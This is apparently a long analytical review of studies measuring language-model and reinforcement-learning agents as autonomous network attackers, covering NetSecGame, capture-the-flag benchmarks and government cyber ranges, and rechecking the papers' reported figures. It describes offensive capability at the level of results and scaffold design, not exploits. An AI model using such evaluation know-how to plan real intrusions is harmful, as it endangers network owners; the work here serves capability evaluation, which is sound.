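Several entries fail this check, and most of them look like slips that leave the main comparison intact.

- **GPT-3.5-turbo with a single prompt** has a return of −100 in episodes of at most 60 moves. With no wins and no defender, the lowest possible return is −60. All the other results for the six combinations fit a 60-move limit, so this one probably comes from a run with a limit of 100.
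- **The random agent in the full defended scenario** has a return of +65.11 with a win rate of 2.18%. Even if each of those wins took the minimum of five moves, they would add only about 2 points to the average. A minus sign is almost certainly missing, since −65.11 fits the agent's 93.95% detection rate and an average game of about 20 moves.
- **The random agent's undefended win rates** seem to have changed places. As printed, it won more often in the larger network, and its return there implies an average of 64 moves in games that stop at 60. If 19.43% belongs to the small scenario and 13.21% to the full one, both returns fit.

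The table's detection rates for the random agents in the small scenario seem too low. It says the defender caught the agent that never repeats in only 15.81% of games, yet this agent's win rate fell from 54.76% to 16.28% when the defender was present. The defender can only end games, so it can't prevent more wins than it makes detections. A detection rate near 80% would fit the agent's return, and the printed rate for the same agent in the full scenario is 83.63%. Rigaki and colleagues compare GPT-4's detection rate of 16.67% with the low printed rates and place it just behind a random agent. The defender probably caught GPT-4 and Q-learning (16.28%) far less often than it caught either random agent.

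The undefended returns for Q-learning are the most troubling because they don't fit the win rates. In the full scenario, a win rate of 58.74% and a return of 48.0 imply an average of 10.7 moves per episode. But without a defender, every lost game must run to the 60-move limit, so the 41% of games that the agent lost would alone add almost 25 moves to the average. The small scenario has a milder form of the same problem, since its figures leave less than half a move for each win.

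If the win rates and returns are both right, the Q-learning agent's games in the full scenario must have stopped after 18 moves or fewer. GPT-4 needed about 23 moves for a typical win there, so it would have lost many games under such a limit, and the comparison would be badly unfair to Q-learning. The returns may instead be wrong and the win rates right, in which case the comparison is unaffected. Rigaki and colleagues add to the doubt by reporting exactly the same Q-learning results in *Hackphyr* for a limit of 100 moves. An agent that gets stuck might win no more often with extra time, but its return would have to fall, since each lost game would score 40 points lower.

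The Q-learning figures for the defended setting pass the check, so the results are more reliable for the one setting where the trained agent clearly beat GPT-4 than for the two where it clearly lost.

### The later versions

In the conference paper, Rigaki and colleagues left the −100, the +65.11 and the random agents' low detection rates unchanged in the tables. They corrected only a sentence that had attributed the 15.81% to the wrong random agent. *Hackphyr* does report a negative return for the random agent in the full defended scenario, as expected (−66.56 with a limit of 100 moves). Without a defender, that agent wins more often in the small scenario (40.99%) than in the full one (31.16%), which is also expected.

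*Prompt. Exploit. Repeat* (Rigaki, Lukáš and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the paper published as a book chapter, reports success rates of 100% without a defender and up to 53.3% in the hardest defended scenarios. The increase from 50%, which is one win in 30 games, probably comes from a longer move limit. *Hackphyr* gives the same 53.33% for GPT-4 in the full defended scenario with 100 moves, a figure it takes from the original experiments. Rigaki's doctoral thesis, *Offensive Applications of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025), also uses the 100-move limit for the language models.

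The chapter strengthened the claim about reinforcement learning, although the numbers had barely changed. Its abstract describes the language models as "outperforming conventional RL agents", and the Stratosphere laboratory's announcement of the chapter, *Exploring LLMs for Cybersecurity*, repeats this right after quoting the 53.3%. In *Hackphyr*, however, Q-learning wins 71% of the time in the full defended scenario, and Rigaki and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes did better than GPT-4 against the defender. The original wording, "similar or better" in most scenarios, is closer to the evidence.

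### What the language model costs

GPT-4 can start playing immediately, but each game costs more than it would with a trained Q-learning agent. At two prompts per move, the 30 undefended games in the small scenario took about 1,000 calls to a paid service. Rigaki and colleagues put the price of GPT-4 at 30 times that of GPT-3.5, and considered it the only model at the time that could solve several scenarios without further training. The Q-learning agent first trains for 50,000 episodes, then chooses each move by looking up a row in a table. GPT-4 is the obvious choice for a single attack on an unfamiliar network, but the trained agent could easily be cheaper for thousands of games on the same network.

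The experiment is also difficult to repeat because it relies on a commercial model. OpenAI released new versions every few months, and Rigaki and colleagues warn that the behaviour of such models on a specialised task can drift from one version to the next. A trained Q-learning table changes only if someone trains it further. The researchers saw open models as a solution, because a team can publish the exact model it tested.

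GPT-4 was less likely than weaker models to invent machines or data, but like them it learned nothing from a failed episode. After the defender caught it for searching too many machines in a row, it started the next episode with the same prompt and could make the same mistake again. Rigaki and colleagues planned to add a summary of each episode to the next prompt so that the agent could learn from detections without reinforcement learning.

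## Do the results hold on networks the agents have not seen?

The 2023 Q-learning agent trained and was tested on a network whose addresses never changed, while the language models faced new addresses in every episode. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Lukáš, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of attacker on the same change of addresses. They made six versions of one NetSecGame network that differed only in the addresses of the machines and subnets. The trained agents practised on five versions and then attacked the sixth.

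A language model agent with no practice won 95% of its games on the sixth version. The best agent trained by reinforcement learning won 66%, and the ordinary deep Q-networks did worse than an agent that picked legal moves at random. It is unclear whether the new addresses caused the trained agents' lower win rates.

The network has five clients, five servers and an outside server, like the full scenario of 2023. It also has a firewall that lets the clients reach only three of the five servers, so an attacker may have to take over one server before it can attack another. The attacker starts from a random client, faces no defender and has 100 moves to copy the right data out.

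### What a new address does to a trained agent

An ordinary Q-learning table has a separate row for each exact state, including the addresses. If the database server's address is 192.168.1.3 during training, then after enough episodes the row for "database service found on 192.168.1.3" has a high value for exploiting that service.

In the sixth version, the same server has the address 10.9.4.3. The agent finds the same database service on it, but what it learned is stored in the table under an address that no longer exists, and no row contains the new one. Every move therefore has the same starting value, and nothing in the table favors the exploit over another scan.

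A neural network produces an output even for a state that was not in its training, but whether that output is good depends on how the state is represented to the agent.

| Form of the state | During practice | In the sixth version |
|---|---|---|
| Exact state (ordinary Q-table) | 192.168.1.3 with a database | An unknown row |
| Text turned into a vector (DDQN) | One vector | A different vector |
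| Numerical features (DQN, meta-learning) | One service found, not controlled, and so on | The same numbers |
| Role (role-based Q-learning) | Uncontrolled host with a database port | The same role |
| Prompt (ReAct, LLM-BERT) | Text with the old address | Text with the new address, which the model can copy into its move |

### How the agents work

The **DQN** computes twelve numbers for every legal move, none of which is an address. Three describe the machine the move starts from, such as how many services it runs. Six describe the target, such as whether the attacker controls it or knows of data on it, and three describe the known network as a whole. A neural network estimates each move's value from these numbers, and the agent makes the move with the highest estimate. The team trained it for 1,000 episodes on each of the five versions. A second variant keeps an extra store of moves that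 led to progress so that it can learn from them more often.

The **DDQN** (double deep Q-network) adds a second copy of the network that changes more slowly, to keep the value estimates from getting too high. This agent receives the whole state as text, including addresses. A small language model converts the text into a vector, called an embedding, which the Q-network uses to estimate the value of every action in the game. Because the game gives no positive reward before the win, the team added a bonus for moves that changed the state and a penalty for moves that didn't.

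**Role-based Q-learning**, which Lukáš and colleagues call the conceptual agent, puts a translator between the game and an ordinary Q-table. A machine with port 22 open becomes "host0-port22/TCP", and the table contains only such names. After the agent chooses a move, the translator turns the name back into an address, typically picking at random if several machines fit. Hand-written rules also remove pointless moves, such as repeating an action or exploiting a machine the attacker already controls.

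**Meta-learning** trains an agent to learn quickly. In the method called MAML, the agent plays 30 episodes on one version and uses them to update its weights θ in three small steps. It then plays 10 more episodes with the updated weights θ′, and the results determine how to change the original θ. With a single practice step, the two updates are

θ′ = θ − α ∇L_practice(θ)

θ ← θ − β ∇L_test(θ′)

L is a loss, which is low when the agent plays well, ∇L is its gradient with respect to θ in both lines, and α and β set the step sizes. Training therefore favours starting weights that let the agent play well after a little practice, even if it plays badly before it. Reptile, which needs less computation, just moves θ part of the way towards θ′. Both agents use the DQN's twelve features and practise on the sixth version for 150 episodes before their 350 scored ones, so the network is no longer strictly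 unseen when the scoring starts.

**ReAct** is the two-prompt scaffold from 2023. It keeps the last ten actions in the prompt and stores nothing between episodes. It now uses gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025.

In **LLM-BERT**, gpt-oss-120b writes the analysis, as in ReAct, but much smaller language models choose the move. One picks the type of action, and another, specialised in that type, fills in the addresses. The team trained the smaller models to imitate 13,109 useful moves from games that ReAct had won on the five practice versions. LLM-BERT therefore learned from games played in the environment, but through supervised learning rather than RL.

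### The results on the sixth version

| Agent | Practice episodes | Win rate | Average moves per win |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | None | 95.1% | 27.8 |
| Role-based Q-learning | 331,000 | 65.5% | 49.9 |
| LLM-BERT | None of its own | 51.6% | 29.2 |
| MAML | 100,000, plus 150 on the sixth version | 40.0% | 62.0 |
| Random legal moves | None | 6.0% | Not given |
| DQN, extra store | 5,000 | 3.1% | 15.3 |
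| Reptile | 100,000, plus 150 on the sixth version | 2.8% | 58.4 |
| DQN | 5,000 | 2.1% | 10.3 |
| DDQN | Until learning levelled off | 0% | No wins |

ReAct won 250 of 263 games. It also needed far fewer moves per win than the two successful RL agents, role-based Q-learning and MAML.

The paper's summary of returns makes much of this difference hard to see. It lists an average return of 62.0 for role-based Q-learning and 63.9 for ReAct, but the two figures are on different scales. The role-based agent trained with its own rewards, +1,000 for a win and −100 for running out of time. With a win rate of 65.53%, its average return is 0.6553 × 1,000 − 0.3447 × 100 = 620.8. The paper reports this figure elsewhere, and the summary seems to show it divided by ten. On the game's own scale, which also deducts 10 points for a loss, an agent that wins 65.5% of its games and takes 67.2 moves on average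 has a return of about −5.

LLM-BERT also took more than twice as many moves to win on the sixth version as on a practice version, averaging 29.2 rather than 12.9, although it won a similar share of games. It won 51.6% on the sixth and 52.2% on the practice version, which Lukáš and colleagues describe as a minimal gap.

### Are the addresses to blame?

Lukáš and colleagues conclude that agents fail on the sixth version if their policies depend on addresses. The DQN is a poor example of this because its twelve features contain no addresses. Renaming the machines doesn't change those features, so it should barely affect how the agent plays.

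The DQN's win rate still seems to fall sharply. When the team trained and tested it on a single version, it won 25% of its games, or 35% with the extra store. After training on five versions, it won only 2% to 3% on the sixth. However, these figures come from different training runs, so the drop combines the effect of a new network with the effect of a different training schedule. A fair test would train the agent on five versions, then compare its results on one of those five with its results on the sixth. The paper's analysis of the agent's behaviour includes such a comparison for the simpler DQN. That agent won about as often on a familiar version as on the sixth, but it won less often than the random agent even on the familiar version, so it had hardly any skill to transfer.

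The DQN may have been getting stuck in loops. By the end of training, when it sometimes moved at random, it won 37% of its games. In the test it always made its top-rated move, and it won 2%. Even the DQN that stayed on one version fell from 48% to 25% when the random moves stopped. The few wins on the sixth version took only about ten moves on average, which fits an agent that either wins early or gets stuck. MAML uses the same twelve features but draws its moves at random, favouring those it rates higher, and it won 40%. MAML also had much more practice, so the random draws can't explain the whole difference, but its result shows that the features contain enough information to win.

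The DDQN is better evidence for the role of addresses. The team embedded states from the same scenario under four address ranges and plotted the embeddings. They formed four separate clusters, so the Q-network received quite different inputs for states that meant the same thing. However, the paper reports conflicting win rates for this agent on familiar networks. The results section gives 100% on all five practice versions, while the behavioural analysis gives 0% on a familiar one. Both could be true if the agent, which trained on the versions one after another, forgot each as it learned the next. The fall from 100% to 0% would then be partly due to forgetting. If the agent never won on familiar networks, its failure on the sixth is not evidence about the effect of addresses.

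Role-based Q-learning never sees an address, and four of its five training runs ended with a win rate of at least 95% in test games. Yet it won only 65.5% of games on the sixth version, so removing the addresses didn't eliminate the drop. One possible cause is the running number in names like "host0", which might depend on the order in which the game lists the machines.

It's also hard to tell how much of the 65.5% comes from learning. The role-based agent's rules prevent it from repeating a move, and in 2023 a similar rule alone raised a random agent's win rate from below 20% to above 40%. The random agent in the new study has no such rule. Running it with the role-based agent's rules would have shown how much the 331,000 episodes added.

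Lukáš and colleagues acknowledge that their agents differ in computing power, built-in knowledge and access to the test network, and that they left out some RL designs meant for changing networks. One such design represents the network as a graph of machines and connections, so what the agent learns about a machine depends on its place in the graph. King, Bowman and Huang (2025) used this design for defenders in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They found that the leading entries in a defence contest were "very brittle" when the attacker changed, while their own agent coped with attackers it had not trained against. A graph-based attacker would have been a stronger competitor for ReAct than any of the RL agents it beat.

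### How reliable is the 95%?

The paper gives ReAct's win rate as 95% ± 22. Any agent that wins 95% of its games has this spread, because the standard deviation of a single game's result is √(p(1 − p)) for an agent that wins with probability p, which is 0.22 for p = 0.95. The large spread is therefore not a sign that the agent is sensitive to chance, although Lukáš and colleagues read it that way.

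The uncertainty in the win rate itself is much smaller, because it shrinks as the number of games grows. The 95% Wilson interval for 250 wins in 263 games is 92% to 97%. The paper's ± 3.16 for LLM-BERT is a standard error, which already takes the number of games into account. The standard error for ReAct is 1.3, so the team measured ReAct's win rate more precisely than LLM-BERT's.

A better reason to be cautious about the 95% is that a different test version could have given a noticeably lower result, which the Wilson interval doesn't account for. ReAct also played the five practice versions, to produce the training data for LLM-BERT, and won 142 games on one version and 199 on another. The number of games played on each version isn't reported, but if it was the same, ReAct won at most 71% on the version with 142 wins. Lukáš and colleagues recommend testing on more address ranges.

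In 12 of its 13 losses, ReAct kept proposing invalid moves until it used up its allowance, after about 96 moves on average. Lukáš and colleagues think this may be a problem of execution more than of planning. ReAct might win some of these games with a scaffold that broke such loops, but producing valid moves is part of the task in NetSecGame. The paper also describes ReAct as choosing from a list of valid moves, which is hard to reconcile with these losses.

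The model was not trained with reinforcement learning in the environment, but OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to train it for other tasks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that after pre-training, OpenAI trained both models with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those it used for o3, an earlier reasoning model. The training problems came from coding, mathematics, science and other fields, and OpenAI also taught the models to use tools. The study's label "pretrained" omits this later training, as it did for GPT-4 in 2023. The pre-training data runs to June 2024, by which time NetSecGame's code was public.

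### A different layout in the same simulator

*DefenderBench* tests language models on two simulated CyberBattleSim networks, with the same rules and simple scaffold for both. One is the twelve-machine chain from 2023. The other, ToyCTF, has a less regular layout and, despite its name, is not a capture-the-flag challenge. Each model had five runs of up to 100 moves on each network. The score is the average share of machines taken over, not the share of runs won.

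| Model | Chain | ToyCTF |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 90% | 47% |
| o3 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 50% |
| Random actions | 19% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 17% |

The score seems to include the machine the attacker starts with. The weakest models on the chain generally took over nothing but still scored 8.3%, which is one machine in twelve. Similarly, the many scores of about 17% on ToyCTF probably belong to models that never got beyond the first machine.

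Success on the chain was a poor predictor of success on ToyCTF, the other network. Llama 3.3 70B captured the whole chain in an average of 26.5 moves, close to the minimum of 22, but captured only a third of ToyCTF. A model can finish the chain by repeating the same two moves, but ToyCTF has no such pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model to capture all of ToyCTF, and it needed 75 moves on average, compared with 50 on the chain.

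The prompt also affected the scores. When models in DefenderBench reasoned step by step before each action, GPT-4o's average over the two networks rose from 56% to 73%, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 61% to 45%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is weak evidence of what current models can do. It does show that a model can score perfectly on one layout and poorly on the next, even when no training has fitted it to the first.

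### Harder changes than new addresses

Changing the addresses is one of the mildest ways to alter a network, because the number of machines, their services, the connections between them and the attacker's goal all stay the same. Harder tests would add subnets, introduce services that were absent during practice, make some legal moves fail, or include a defender that reacts.

New services would affect role-based Q-learning much as new addresses affect an ordinary Q-table, because a machine with an unfamiliar combination of open ports gets a name that has no row in the table. The DDQN has a fixed set of outputs, one for each action, so it would need a new output layer for a larger network with more possible actions. A language model only needs a longer prompt, though it may make more mistakes with it.

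Moving to another simulator is even harder, because the state description and the set of actions both change. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) addresses this for RL agents by separating the part that interprets the state from the part that carries out actions. It covers NetSecGame, CyberBattleSim and two other environments.

A language model can be useful on new layouts by writing an attack program in advance instead of choosing every move. In *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations* (2026), language models wrote three attack programs, which then ran on six simulated networks. The best program succeeded in 94.5% of runs overall and in every run on five of the networks, which implies about 67% on the sixth. A simpler program that probed everything it could reach succeeded in 80% and tended to fail where firewalls divided the network. Success on simulated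 networks like these may therefore be better evidence of a sensible prewritten procedure than of an attacker's ability to plan as it goes.

### Larger and emulated networks

An emulated network runs real software on virtual machines, so the attacker has to issue commands that work. OpenAI tested its models on five small emulated scenarios for the gpt-oss model card in 2025. No model solved any of them, even with a rough plan of the attack. The models tested included versions of gpt-oss-120b, which later won 95% of its games on the renamed NetSecGame network. Its high score in the simulator therefore did not mean that it could carry out an attack, even on a small network.

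*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) helps explain the gap. The researchers built 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, based partly on reports of real attacks. The best existing language model system, which issued its own low-level commands, obtained important data or control of a key machine in only 3 of the 40. In a closer study of ten networks, this system carried out 1% to 30% of the necessary tasks correctly, depending on the network and the model. It also attempted irrelevant tasks and filled its prompt with old output.

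Their own system, Incalmo, lets the language model choose high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or taking over a machine, and passes each task to a specialised program that carries it out. These tasks are very similar to NetSecGame's five actions, except that they have real effects. Incalmo succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks, and it still succeeded in most of them with a smaller, cheaper model. This suggests that choosing moves, the skill that NetSecGame tests, carries over to larger and more realistic networks if the model is given reliable tools to carry out those moves.

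Ready-made actions alone are not enough. Singer and colleagues also tried Caldera, a tool with more than 1,000 prepared actions and several ways of choosing among them without a language model, and it made little progress. But Caldera's actions differ from Incalmo's, so the comparison does not isolate the language model's contribution.

Later models needed less help. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 attacked eight scenarios from the same benchmark, with an hour for each and no defender. It captured 67 of 164 flags, including every flag in four small and medium-sized networks. On a 30-machine company network, it captured 20 of 30 flags.

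Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs longer tests, which it calls cyber ranges. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one called The Last Ones, an attack of 32 steps across about 20 machines in four subnets. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and AISI reports that this version also solved a second range in 3 of 10.

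Both of those ranges contain a planned sequence of weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, including all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended.

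These models found their way through a network without being given a route, which is a far harder test of generalisation than a change of addresses. But Zero Energy had no active defenders, and a defender lowered GPT-4's win rate in 2023.

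## How well do language models solve capture-the-flag challenges?

In 2023, GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 CTF challenges written for high-school students. A year later, another team solved 81 of the 85 it considered usable, mostly by improving the scaffold. By December 2026, two OpenAI models were breaking into a hardened company network in every completed test run. But an April 2026 study found that the best of ten models completed only about a third of the steps in fairly easy challenges. The two 2026 results are compatible because they come from very different models and budgets.

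### Real tools instead of five moves

A NetSecGame attacker chooses among five moves, and the simulator keeps a list of everything the attacker has found. In a CTF challenge, the agent gets a short description, a command line, and some files or the address of a machine. It can type any command or write any program, but it has to work out what happened from the output, which might be an error message or hundreds of lines with one useful detail.

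*Language Agents as Hackers* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) introduced an environment of this kind, InterCode-CTF. An agent receives a reward of 1 for submitting the right flag and 0 for running out of turns, so an agent that nearly solves a challenge scores the same as one that makes no progress.

Typing at random would practically never find a flag, so an RL agent that started from scratch would have no reward to learn from. The 95 printable characters on a keyboard can form about 4 × 10³⁹ different 20-character lines, and almost none of them is a working command, let alone a useful one. Random play works far better in NetSecGame, where an agent that picked legal moves at random without repeating any won more than half of the small undefended games. Yang and colleagues point out that earlier RL research on CTFs typically kept to one kind of problem, such as attacks on a website's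 database.

CTF challenges are harder than a simulator in most respects, but they are also where pre-training can replace the most practice. A language model has a big head start because its training data covers the commands and tools that people use.

### The first studies

In one of the earliest experiments, *Getting pwn'd by AI* (Happe and Cito, 2023) gave GPT-3.5-turbo an ordinary user's account on a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine and told it to become root, the account that controls the whole system, rather than find a flag. A script ran each command the model proposed and sent back the output, with no person involved. The model routinely gained root, although the paper gives no success rate. It did well when one command revealed a weakness and the next could exploit it. But it also asked for lists of programs that might be exploitable and then did nothing with them, which Happe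 and Cito take as a sign that either the script or the model was poor at planning several steps ahead.

In *Using Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Capture-The-Flag Challenges and Certification Questions* (Tann, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a person typed questions to each chatbot, ran the commands it suggested and pasted back the results. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, solved six of seven challenges, Google's Bard solved two and Microsoft's Bing solved one. But the person did some of the thinking. In one web challenge, the person named the scanning tool to use in the first question to ChatGPT, and in the last question asked for an attack on one of the two weaknesses ChatGPT had suggested. ChatGPT's score therefore shows what a student can do with a chatbot, and is little evidence of what the chatbot can do alone.

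In October 2023, *LLMs Killed the Script Kiddie* (Moskal, Laney and colleagues, 2023) again tested a model working without a person. (A script kiddie is an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's tools.) GPT-3.5-turbo repeatedly picked the next stage of the attack, wrote a command and summarised the result. For the main test, the researchers exposed ten services on a vulnerable machine, one at a time, and gave the model ten tries at each. It gained access in 51 of the 100 tries.

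The model's success depended heavily on the service. It succeeded at least six times out of ten on six of the services and never on the other four. On several services it proposed the same action in all ten tries, so the experiment is closer to ten tests than to a hundred. One of the four failures was a mail service that, as configured, had no weakness to find. The other three needed a password or an attack on a web page, whereas most of the successes only required the model to pick the right ready-made exploit from a standard toolkit. Moskal and colleagues also show one complete attack in three stages, in which the model collected system files but never managed to send them out.

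Yang and colleagues ran the first of these studies with a large set of tasks. They took 100 from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students, and gave GPT-4 ten turns at each with no human help. GPT-4 solved 40. It did best in general skills, where it solved 20 of 33, and much worse in cryptography, where it solved 4 of 19. It solved none of the four tasks in binary exploitation, which involves making a compiled program misbehave.

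When GPT-4 solved a challenge, it did so within four turns. If its first idea failed, it tended to repeat the same command with small changes, so most of its remaining turns were useless. Yang and colleagues couldn't get results for GPT-3.5 because it didn't reliably reply with code that the environment could run. Happe and Cito's script and Moskal's loop had both worked with GPT-3.5, an early sign of how much results depend on the scaffold.

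Shao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges*, tested models on 26 harder challenges from the 2023 qualifying round of New York University's CSAW contest. The models could run commands, create files, take compiled programs apart and check flags. Each model had ten attempts at every challenge, without human help. GPT-4 solved 12 challenges, GPT-3.5 solved 6 and the open-weight model Mixtral solved 5. The success rates by category imply that about 30% of GPT-4's individual attempts succeeded.

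With those 12 solutions, GPT-4 would have finished 135th of the 1,176 teams in the real contest. That rank is less impressive than it seems because the median team scored only 225 points, against GPT-4's 1,319, and many teams may have solved a few easy challenges and left. The ranking also doesn't account for GPT-4's repeated attempts. A better comparison is probably with eight student teams that attempted the same 26 challenges with ChatGPT's help. They solved between 2 and 12, so GPT-4 on its own matched the best of them.

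When GPT-4 failed, it gave up or returned nothing in 37% of cases, submitted a wrong flag in 29% and misused the command line in 25%. NetSecGame doesn't test for this last kind of error because it makes an exploit a single move.

| Study | Model | Tasks | Human help during the attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happe and Cito | GPT-3.5-turbo | One vulnerable machine | None | Routinely gained root, no rate given |
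| Tann and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 7 challenges | A person asked the questions and ran the commands | 6 solved |
| Moskal and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | 10 services, 10 tries each | None | Access in 51 of 100 tries |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4 | 100 school-level challenges | None | 40 solved |
| Shao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 26 contest challenges | None | 12 solved, with ten attempts each |

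Shao and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 21 challenges with a person relaying messages and giving feedback, and it solved 11. (The paper sometimes labels this test as fully automated, but the method it describes has a person in it.)

### How much came from the scaffold?

The 40% on InterCode-CTF was a poor estimate of what language models could do. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tried a series of scaffolds on the same 100 tasks for Palisade Research. They dropped 15 tasks because twelve depended on internet resources that were no longer available, two required the model to look at images, and one had a flag that no longer matched. They count a task as solved if any of the allowed attempts finds the flag.

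| Scaffold | Model | Tries per task | Solved, of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-4 | 1 | 40 |
| Original | GPT-4o | 1 | 26 |
| Original | o1-preview | 1 | 49 |
| Original | GPT-4 | 10 | 53 |
| Original | GPT-4o | 10 | 43 |
| ReAct with a planning step | GPT-4o | 5 | 79 |
| ReAct with a planning step | GPT-4o, with o1-preview writing the plan | 5 | 81 |

GPT-4o's increase from 43 to 79 is the fairest measure of the scaffold's effect, since the model stayed the same and the better result took half as many tries. The original scaffold showed the model only its last five actions and cut each output to 500 characters. The new one showed the whole history, kept up to 3,500 characters of each output and allowed 30 turns instead of 10. It also had more security software preinstalled. Turtayev and colleagues consider the switch to ReAct their most important improvement.

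Newer models account for little of the gain. In the original scaffold, GPT-4o solved far fewer tasks than the older GPT-4. The reasoning model o1-preview did better than both, but in the final version it only wrote the plan. This added two solved tasks, which could easily be luck. Turtayev and colleagues did not run the 2023 version of GPT-4 in the new scaffold, so its score there is unknown.

Extra tries explain only part of the improvement. If every task had the same chance p of success on each try, k tries would solve a share of

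1 − (1 − p)^k

GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 tasks on one try. If it had the same 31% chance of solving each task on every try, ten tries would solve 97% of them. Ten tries actually solved 51%, so the tasks clearly weren't alike, and GPT-4o failed about half of them on all ten tries. More tries help with tasks that the model sometimes solves, but something else has to change for it to solve a task it never solves.

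Turtayev and colleagues then altered their best setup in one respect at a time.

| Change to the best setup | Solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No extra software | 78 |
| Commands stop after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No structured output | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

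Structured output, which makes the model reply in a format that the scaffold can always read, contributed more than planning. It is a feature of GPT-4o, so part of the scaffold's apparent contribution depended on a newer model. Most of the other changes each reduced the number of solved tasks by three or four. The table has no version without ReAct, but an early version with GPT-4o, ReAct and only ten turns reached 83%.

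The final 95% somewhat overstates how well the model does. If the 15 dropped tasks count as failures, the score is 81 of 100, which is still twice the original result. The team also improved the scaffold over several weeks while checking its results on these same tasks, and installed software that the model had tried to use on them. The scaffold might therefore do worse on new tasks. OpenAI's training data also probably included some of the tasks.

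Even so, published scores on this one collection vary widely. Turtayev and colleagues list 29% for Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 1.0 and 72% for EnIGMA, a scaffold with interactive tools such as debuggers. A low score in a CTF study often reflects the scaffold as much as the model.

### Harder contests

By the end of 2024, school-level tasks were no longer useful for measuring progress. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) had by then assembled 40 tasks from four professional competitions, which it describes as ranging from toy puzzles to accurate simulations of professional hacking. It also splits tasks into subtasks, which give partial credit and can serve as hints. In the first tests, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solved 7 of the 40 tasks (17.5%) without hints, and no agent solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

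*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reviews later results on Cybench, InterCode-CTF and a collection from New York University. Language models without a scaffold do best in text-heavy categories, such as cryptography and forensics, and worse at attacking compiled programs. Scaffolds raise scores in every category, most for web challenges and least for cryptography that requires new mathematics.

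These categories are very broad. Cryptography is among the stronger ones in the review, but GPT-4 failed all four cryptography challenges that Shao and colleagues gave it. Exploiting a known weakness in a standard cipher is a very different task from breaking a cipher the organisers invented. The review found that agents in live contests up to July 2026, before OpenAI's GPT-6 models came out, still struggled with new mathematics, custom-made logic and race conditions, which are bugs that depend on the exact timing of two operations.

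By 2026, testers were using harder collections for the strongest models, such as AISI's set of expert-level CTF tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among the best models AISI had tested. According to *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds*, a summary on the DEV Community website, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert tasks, ahead of Claude Mythos Preview (68.6%), GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%). The gap between the top two is too small to say which is better.

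Models have more room for improvement on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges based on real systems. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test models on it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges (38%), while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

### Two very different results from 2026

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, April 2026) tested ten models on DeepRed, a set of ten vulnerable virtual machines of low to moderate difficulty, and concluded that current agents "remain limited". That December, AISI reported that two models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest test network, in every completed run.

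| | DeepRed | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2026 | December 2026 |
| Best models | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Target | Ten single machines, each with a planted solution | A hardened company network with no planted route |
| Limit or length | 60 steps | 5 hours 18 minutes in the fastest run |
| Measure | Average share of checkpoints reached | Complete success |
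| Result | 35% | 11 of 11 and 12 of 12 completed runs |
| Active defenders | None | None |

Some scores measure partial progress, while others count solved challenges. Al-Kaswan and colleagues divided each challenge into checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering a password or gaining full control of the machine. GPT-5.1 Codex Max reached 35% of the checkpoints on average over three runs of each challenge, the next best model reached 22%, and the weakest reached 5%. In preliminary tests, no agent captured the final flag on any of the ten machines, so counting only solved challenges would have given every model a score of zero.

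A language model judged which checkpoints each agent had reached. This is unlikely to have distorted the results much, because the model agreed with human raters nearly as closely as they agreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 between the model and the human raters and 0.78 among the human raters.

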